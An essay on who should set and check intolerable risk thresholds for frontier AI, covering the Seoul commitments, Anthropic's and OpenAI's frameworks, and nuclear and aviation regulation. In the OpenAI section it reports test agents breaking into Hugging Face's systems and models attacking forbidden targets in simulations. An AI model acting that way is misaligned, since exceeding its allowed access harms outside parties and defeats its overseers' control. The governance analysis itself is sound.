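# Who should set and check intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI

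## What is decided when a threshold is set and when it is checked

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments and researchers worry that such models could help criminals attack power grids or hospitals, help terrorists obtain biological weapons, or escape the control of the people who run them. An intolerable risk threshold is a point beyond which a severe risk from an AI model is unacceptable unless someone adequately reduces it. The wording comes from commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. People have since disagreed about who should set these thresholds and who should check whether a model has passed them.

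### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international safety standards in defining risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. A risk threshold limits that combination. For example, the limit might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

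The example that writers on AI cite most comes from aviation. US regulations require that any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with many possible catastrophic failures carries a larger total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) somewhat loosely describes the figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The FAA states that the figure is not a target for accident rates, and that a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience shows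 that the failure can happen.

A capability threshold specifies something a model can do and, usually, the safeguards the developer must then have in place. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through acquiring a biological weapon, nobody outside the company gets access until certain protections work. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. But it is much easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend defining risk thresholds first, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. Industry has mostly skipped the first step. Developers' frameworks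 rely on capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly because reliable estimates of risk do not exist.

A red line prohibits a capability or behaviour regardless of safeguards, whereas a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue once its safeguards are good enough. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of red lines to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines outright.

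These terms have no universally accepted definitions, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes an expert session that the intergovernmental body held with the UK AI Security Institute at the AI Action Summit. The same account notes that some people include the required safeguards in a capability threshold while others leave them out. Some laws also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use those only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

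### Four tasks, and who does them

To use a threshold, someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate, someone has to turn that level into something measurable, someone has to check models against the measure, and someone needs the power to act on a breach. These need not be the same people, so any arrangement has to specify who fills each role.

Setting the tolerated level of risk is a value judgement about how much harm to accept for which benefits, how much cost and delay to impose to reduce risk, and how cautious to be when the figures are poorly known. Experiments cannot settle these questions, and regulators in other fields have answered them very differently. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. AI companies make the same judgement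 whenever they release a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their risk tolerance as often set implicitly, through policy and practice. Participants in the OECD session pointed out that stating the tolerance as a precise probability can hide how much of it is a choice about values.

Turning the level into a test is technical work, but the choices involved can change the result. Someone must define the event, the period, the territory and the baseline for comparison. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month period would fit the way companies plan, but it would miss a weapon that takes several years to build. Developers often look only at marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or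 a competitor's model.

Whoever designs the test also needs a risk model, an account of the steps by which an AI model's capabilities could lead to the feared harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses the risk model to convert one tolerated level of risk into two kinds of measurable limit. One applies to signs of danger, such as scores on a set of hazardous tasks, and the other to signs that the safeguards work.

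Checking means finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer can do this itself (self-assessment), or a state body or third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the company and the government, can do it. Methods include capability tests, attempts to break the safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves novices' performance on a dangerous task.

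Someone then has to respond to a breach. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* says a developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. Koessler and colleagues also list milder responses, such as telling the board or the regulator, giving the regulator a veto, or ordering more tests. The experts at the OECD session left open the question of how to respond.

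### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer trains a new model. Without the model, the chance of a mass-casualty attack somewhere in the world in a given year is 0.5%. The limit is that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to that chance. With no safeguards, the model would raise the chance by 40%, from 0.5% to 0.7%. That is an increase of 0.2 percentage points, twice what the limit allows.

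The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and watches for suspicious accounts. The model passes if these safeguards remove 60% of the increase, leaving 0.08 points, and fails if they remove only 40%, leaving 0.12 points.

| Number | Value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the added risk | 0.1 points | Whoever sets the threshold |
| Yearly chance of an attack without the model | 0.5% | Mainly governments, from intelligence about would-be attackers |
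| Increase from the model without safeguards | 40% | The developer or an outside evaluator, from tests, with experts who judge what the results mean for real attacks |
| Share of the increase that safeguards remove | 60% or 40% | The developer that built them, or an evaluator that tries to defeat them |

The setter supplies the top row. The rest depends on three estimates, and an error in any one can reverse the result. In the version that fails, the safeguards remove 40% of the increase. If the government's analysts had put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.4%, the model would have added 0.096 points and passed. If the evaluators had judged that the model raises the chance by 30% instead of 40%, it would have added 0.09 points and passed. To get the same verdict by moving the limit, the setter would have had to publicly relax it by a fifth, from 0.1 points to 0.12. The checker's estimate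 can therefore decide the outcome as much as the limit does, and people are less likely to notice it.

Errors of that size are easy to make. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that where data are scarce, small changes in assumptions can produce large differences in the estimated risk. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against the record of floods, but there is no such record for the unprecedented catastrophes that thresholds are meant to prevent. The experts also worried that a risk model's total may be only a lower bound on the real risk, because the model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of.

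An honest checker would therefore report a range. Suppose the evidence puts the safeguards somewhere between 40% and 60%. The added risk is then between 0.08 and 0.12 points, with the limit in the middle. The model fails if judged on the pessimistic end of that range but just passes if judged on the midpoint. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for using the cautious end. But how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers is a value judgement, and making it is part of setting the tolerated level. If the setter has not said which point in the range counts, the checker has to decide.

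Setting a risk threshold in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has seen the estimate, that the risk is acceptable after all. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main benefits of thresholds. But they acknowledge that a company that can no longer move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow it. Their suggested remedies include having regulators verify the estimates and having several outside assessors each estimate one step in a chain of events, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it.

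The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a capability threshold. With safeguards that remove 60% of the increase, a model could raise the chance of an attack by 50% before it reached the limit. With safeguards that remove 40%, it could raise the chance by only about 33%. Test designers would look for the score on a set of hazardous tasks that corresponds to such a rise and use it as the capability threshold. Similarly, a model that raises the chance by 40% needs safeguards that remove at least half of the increase. A developer can then compare two test results with two numbers without mentioning probability, but those numbers still depend on the 0.5% and the 0.1 points, so any mistakes in those figures affect the thresholds too.

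It also matters whether the setter states the limit as an absolute or a relative increase. In the example, a rise of 0.1 percentage points is the same as a rise of 20%, but a limit of "no more than 20% above the baseline" would permit ten times as much added risk for a danger with a baseline of 5% as for one with a baseline of 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues want absolute figures for this reason, and point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

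The unit can mislead in a similar way. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the same AI system can appear to have a low probability of causing harm per interaction and a high probability of causing harm at least once over a year. If people hold a billion conversations a year with the model in the example, the 0.08 percentage points of risk that remain after good safeguards come to less than one in a trillion per conversation. That sounds far stricter than the aviation limit, but it describes the same danger as the annual figure.

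Finally, the baseline can drift. If six such models are released one after another, and each adds 0.08 percentage points to the risk in a world that already contains the earlier ones, all six pass, but the yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.5% to 0.98%. Ziosi and colleagues relay this worry under the name "boiling frog". A setter can prevent it by limiting the total risk that all models together may add, but then someone has to divide the allowance among competing companies, and no single developer has the information to check the total.

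### What people weigh in choosing a setter or a checker

Six considerations recur in arguments about who should set thresholds and who should check them. The first is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who would bear the risk have reason to accept a choice made on their behalf. The second is expertise, which is hard to assemble because, as participants noted in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, the people who understand an attack do not always understand how AI changes it. The third is access to information, which is uneven because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. The fourth is independence, meaning whether a body has a stake in the answer it gives, as an auditor does when it also sells services to the developer it audits. The fifth is speed, because evaluators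 with few resources may struggle to keep up with new models and risks. The sixth is enforcement, meaning whether a body can halt a release or only report what it found.

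## Developers who set and check their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments

The company that builds a frontier model usually performs all four tasks itself. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, other developers promised to publish similar policies.

### What the companies promised

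The UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary promises by companies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the text, lists 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. The framework was to state the company's thresholds and what it would do when a model reached them.

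Under the commitments, each company sets its own intolerable risk thresholds. It can define them by what a model can do, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

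Outsiders have a smaller role. The companies agreed to define thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it. A company could meet this commitment by reporting that none of them take part. Companies can withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, though they should still share it with trusted actors.

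Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of companies with a published framework was still twelve in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

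### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both name the people who decide. The version of Anthropic's policy cited here took effect in July 2026, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists no later one. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
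|---|---|---|
| Writing the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the policy and the Board approves it | An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the risk models that the thresholds rest on |
| Declaring a threshold reached | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after internal experts draft a risk report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | The same two officers, who then inform the Board | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice and under the oversight of a Board committee |
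| Changing the policy | The same two officers propose and the Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the leadership rules on its recommendations |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who runs the company's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Almost everyone in the table works for the developer or sits on its board.

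Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds below them to give early warning. In spring 2025 Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the critical level within months. It said it was speeding up its safeguards in response. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and three colleagues, who all work on AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond.

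Both written policies allow outside checks, but each company mostly decides when they happen. OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if good evaluators are available. Its Safety Advisory Group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automating AI research. The public version must also leave out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions, and Anthropic's officers, its Board or the Trust decide whether it does. So an outside review of Anthropic's findings normally depends on a finding by Anthropic itself. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order a review at any time, and it must approve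 the reviewers. That gives people who do not work for Anthropic real power, although the reviewers can only publish criticism and cannot stop a release.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause if it could not do so in time. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to present the policy to the public as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

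Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It recommends, for example, that at its higher thresholds developers protect their models roughly to Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had undertaken to reach a comparable standard itself.

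Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Governments had moved slowly, and the United States had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve without help. The underlying collective action argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

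Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race in which some rivals are careless, a situation Anthropic describes as likely. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in that situation, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so.

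How much the rewrite gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund confirm that earlier versions had such an escape clause in a footnote, but report that many readers had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but softened when they considered the alternatives. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and a company that meant to use the escape clause would have had a reason to play down the danger. They think dropping a promise openly is better than keeping one that nobody will honour.

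That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but not of the arrangement agreed in Seoul. As a signatory, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Its policy now provides for Anthropic to go ahead even when the absolute risk from the industry's models is high, on the argument that its own model adds little. The Board and the Trust must then approve the report, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning. This policy is hard to reconcile with the promise unless "thresholds" means whatever the company's latest policy says they are. The commitments come close to permitting that reading, because they let companies change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

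### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

The rewrite also changed a threshold that one of Anthropic's models was near. Under the old policy, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to publish an "affirmative case" describing the dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and how the company had dealt with them. According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

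Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that threshold and a higher one with a single threshold at the higher level. The timing does not prove that Anthropic made the change to avoid the lower threshold. The company published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 anyway, and the new policy requires a risk report every three to six months. But no one outside the company had to agree to the change, and an outsider who suspected that motive could not rule it out.

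Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated research in October 2024 and had worded it five different ways by July 2026. A model currently reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, and at twice the best sustained rate on record, with automation as a plausible main cause. Because gains compound, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace stayed the same, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The threshold also determines when Anthropic must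 seek an outside review, so each rewording changes when that review is required.

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have a similar history. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In the March 2025 version, the comparable threshold was a model that could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic most recently reworded the higher threshold in May 2026, saying that the new text follows the threat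 more closely. That may be true, but the current wording appears harder to meet, because a model can help a weapons programme a great deal without being able to replace a scarce specialist.

Deciding whether a model has reached these thresholds is difficult even for the company that built it. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests cannot show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. In such cases Anthropic has applied the safeguards without being sure they were necessary. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters for dangerous requests and tighter security.

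Crossing the higher threshold now has modest consequences. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt safeguards that would hold against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold crossed and release the model with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry, provided that it admits the gap in its risk report and explains why the benefits justify it.

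### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too. The definition of severe harm includes a size but no probability, and a risk threshold would need both.

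OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote then that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did.

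On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. The company was also dealing with a separate incident in which agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, though some of that work had resumed under stricter security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

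OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The sequence from "cannot rule out" to release took 27 days.

The evidence that Astra is Critical is fairly strong. The model scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and another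 on an operating system.

The evidence for the safeguards is harder for outsiders to judge. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and filters and monitoring add further protection. But OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *Path to Astra* gives no figure that would have counted as insufficient. It also mentions no completed revision of the framework. Whether it is tolerable for 8.5% of those requests to get past the model depends on how well the other layers work and how much an attacker gains from a success, and OpenAI answered those questions itself.

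Astra is the best example so far of a developer reaching an unwelcome finding about its own product and acting on it. OpenAI delayed a flagship model and accepted inconvenience to legitimate users. It is less clear that the company followed its framework. It continued some work on Astra after 7 August, when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and made the formal finding only once it was ready to call the safeguards adequate. Arguably, the requirement to halt never applied, because OpenAI had specified its safeguards by the time it declared the threshold reached. An outside body with the power to rule on when the threshold was reached might have chosen a different date.

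### Why leave it to developers

Developers see a model first, and they see versions that nobody else does. OpenAI tests a model with its refusals almost entirely removed and the best available tools attached to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Weeks before Astra's release, internal evaluations led OpenAI to suspect that the model was Critical. A checker that could test only released products would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. This access is a good reason to give developers a large part in checking, but it does not show that they should do it alone, since a company can give outsiders access too.

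Developers also know the most about how to test models. A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester prompts it and which tools it has, and OpenAI treats any single result as a lower limit on what the model can do. This knowledge helps developers turn a tolerated level of risk into something they can measure, but it is of little use for choosing that level, which is a value judgement.

Companies can also change their policies and practices quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the rewrite, and OpenAI rebuilt the security of its research systems within weeks. Some of Anthropic's revisions strengthened outside oversight, including one that gave the Trust power to order reviews. But companies can loosen their commitments quickly too, and Anthropic used the same procedure to drop its pledge to pause.

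I find the lack of any other setter the most convincing argument.

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and hoped to discuss proposals at the summit in France. By then, even the basic terms still had no agreed definitions. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports. If companies had waited for a public body, there would have been no thresholds, and lawmakers would have had less to copy. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. For these reasons, some researchers advise companies to set thresholds for now. This argument supports company thresholds only as a temporary measure, and it weakens once someone else can set and check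 them.

### Why not

The most direct objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that declares a threshold reached faces delays, loses sales and uses up computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring alone takes computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic, in justifying the rewrite, acknowledged an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic responded by making a declaration less burdensome, which makes an honest report more likely but also means that less happens after one. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Having someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a threshold has been reached would have addressed the incentive without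 weakening the consequences.

Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Those limits are sensible for one company, but if every developer had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful, which would in effect set the threshold for all of them. Anthropic has a clause that works in the other direction. It promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this clause, but they worry that other companies will take the February rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding the transparency that came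 with it. They also point out that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Even if every company were scrupulous, critics could still object that the people who bear the risk have no say. Newman and colleagues argue that because these risks affect everyone, private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers do not have the last word on safety. The Seoul promise to consult home governments helps only a little. A company headquartered in California need consult only the US government, and only as appropriate, even though a pathogen or computer worm could spread to other countries.

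Developers do not really dispute this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, holds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that setting risk thresholds means "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should follow a multilateral discussion with stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. For now it recommends capability thresholds as a compromise, much as Koessler and colleagues do. But a company that sets a capability threshold makes a value judgement before that discussion has taken place. When it decides how much help with a pathogen is too much, it takes a view on how much risk other people should accept.

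Anthropic goes further than the Forum, writing in its current policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. In the short term, Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this by voluntary agreement. The Forum is vaguer about who should take part. It lists developers, deployers and regulators as examples of people involved in the lifecycle, but doesn't specify whether people who never use a model but could be harmed by it would be included in the discussion.

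## Nuclear and aviation regulators as the model for government-set limits

Reactors and airliners can also kill people who never dealt with the company that runs them. In those industries, a public agency sets a limit on that risk, and the operator has to prove that it stays within the limit. The agency inspects the operator and can take away its licence. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes this division of labour in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It found the roles reversed in AI as of late 2024, with developers defining acceptable risk themselves and governments testing models only if the developers gave them access.

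### How the regulators use their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, adopted its policy on tolerable risk in 1986. Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. The policy also sets two numerical limits. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first limit is one death a year per 2 million people.

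Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also uses a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core, which comes earlier in the chain of events. Such damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet this figure, along with a limit of one in a million on large releases of radiation. But according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. An operator keeps its licence by following detailed regulations on design, construction, testing and operation. The NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors as a group. NRC staff have described the policy as "not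 a regulation", although it influences decisions about whether to order improvements at existing plants. For example, a change that cuts the yearly chance of core damage by one in 10,000 or more counts as a substantial gain in safety, and the agency can order it if the gain justifies the cost.

Accounts of the UK differ too. Koessler and colleagues report that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Behrens and Özcan say that numbers play a smaller part in the UK, where operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The two accounts are compatible if the numbers set the limits of a range and the principle applies within it. An operator that estimates the risk at one in 100,000, a tenth of the upper limit, must still make any further improvement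 whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator argues in a safety case that no such improvements remain, and ONR judges each case individually. If ONR is not satisfied, it can withhold or revoke the licence, and the plant stays shut until the operator has made the required changes and ONR has approved a new safety case.

Aviation comes closest to the simple picture. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit.

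| Regulator | Figure | How the regulator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC (US nuclear) | No more than 0.1% added to the risk of accidental death within a mile, or to the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles | To judge its own regulations, which operators must then follow |
| ONR (UK nuclear) | Yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million | To mark the band within which operators must keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
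| FAA (US aviation) | About one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition | To define what manufacturers must show |

US nuclear regulation comes closest to Koessler and colleagues' advice to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. They describe it as an exception, since most industries compare each project's estimated risk directly with a limit. Under a system like the NRC's, an AI developer would have to show that its model stayed below a capability threshold or had the required safeguards. The regulator would have to work out whether those rules kept the risk tolerable.

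Turning a risk tolerance into a measurable limit can be very hard. In 1986 the NRC proposed that the chance of a large release of radiation should be less than one in a million per reactor per year, but did not define "large". Its staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop. The NRC could discover this mismatch because it had first stated how much risk it would tolerate. Most AI developers have not stated this, so nobody can check their capability thresholds in the same way.

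### How the public came into it

In 1954 Congress told the NRC's predecessor to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left the agency to decide what that meant. For the next two decades regulators relied on cautious engineering assumptions without calculating how much risk remained. They had no method for estimating it until 1975, when the government published its first full study of reactor accident risks.

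Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. The presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry both recommended that the agency explain more clearly what it considered safe enough. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a trial set of numbers in 1980, and the agency held two workshops in 1981, where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed ethics and economics as well as engineering. The NRC published a draft for comment in 1982, revised it in 1983, tested it for two years and adopted the final policy in 1986.

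During the trial, NRC staff compared the goals with several past agency decisions to see whether using the goals would have changed the outcome, but the goals had no role in licensing. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, although that judgement depended on how the staff handled uncertainty.

The commissioners consulted the public on the draft but made the final decisions themselves. They removed the core-damage figure from the policy itself, along with a rule for weighing the cost of safety improvements. They also reduced the radius for the cancer limit from 50 miles around a plant to ten, which made it harder to dilute the risk to close neighbours by averaging it over people who live far away. Many industry commenters thought the 0.1% figure too strict and wanted 1%, but the commissioners kept 0.1%.

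Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into the UK's proposed Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, publish guidance on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. The Executive published the guidance in 1988 and revised it in 1992. According to Behrens and Özcan, the regulator used the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents, as a benchmark for nuclear power stations.

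### Why regulators might be the right setters

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds for AI. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so the choice is between an explicit limit and an implicit one.
2. Choosing a limit is a value judgement.
3. Much of the harm from a severe AI incident would fall on people outside the company.
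4. Regulators therefore have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to choose a limit that is good for society.
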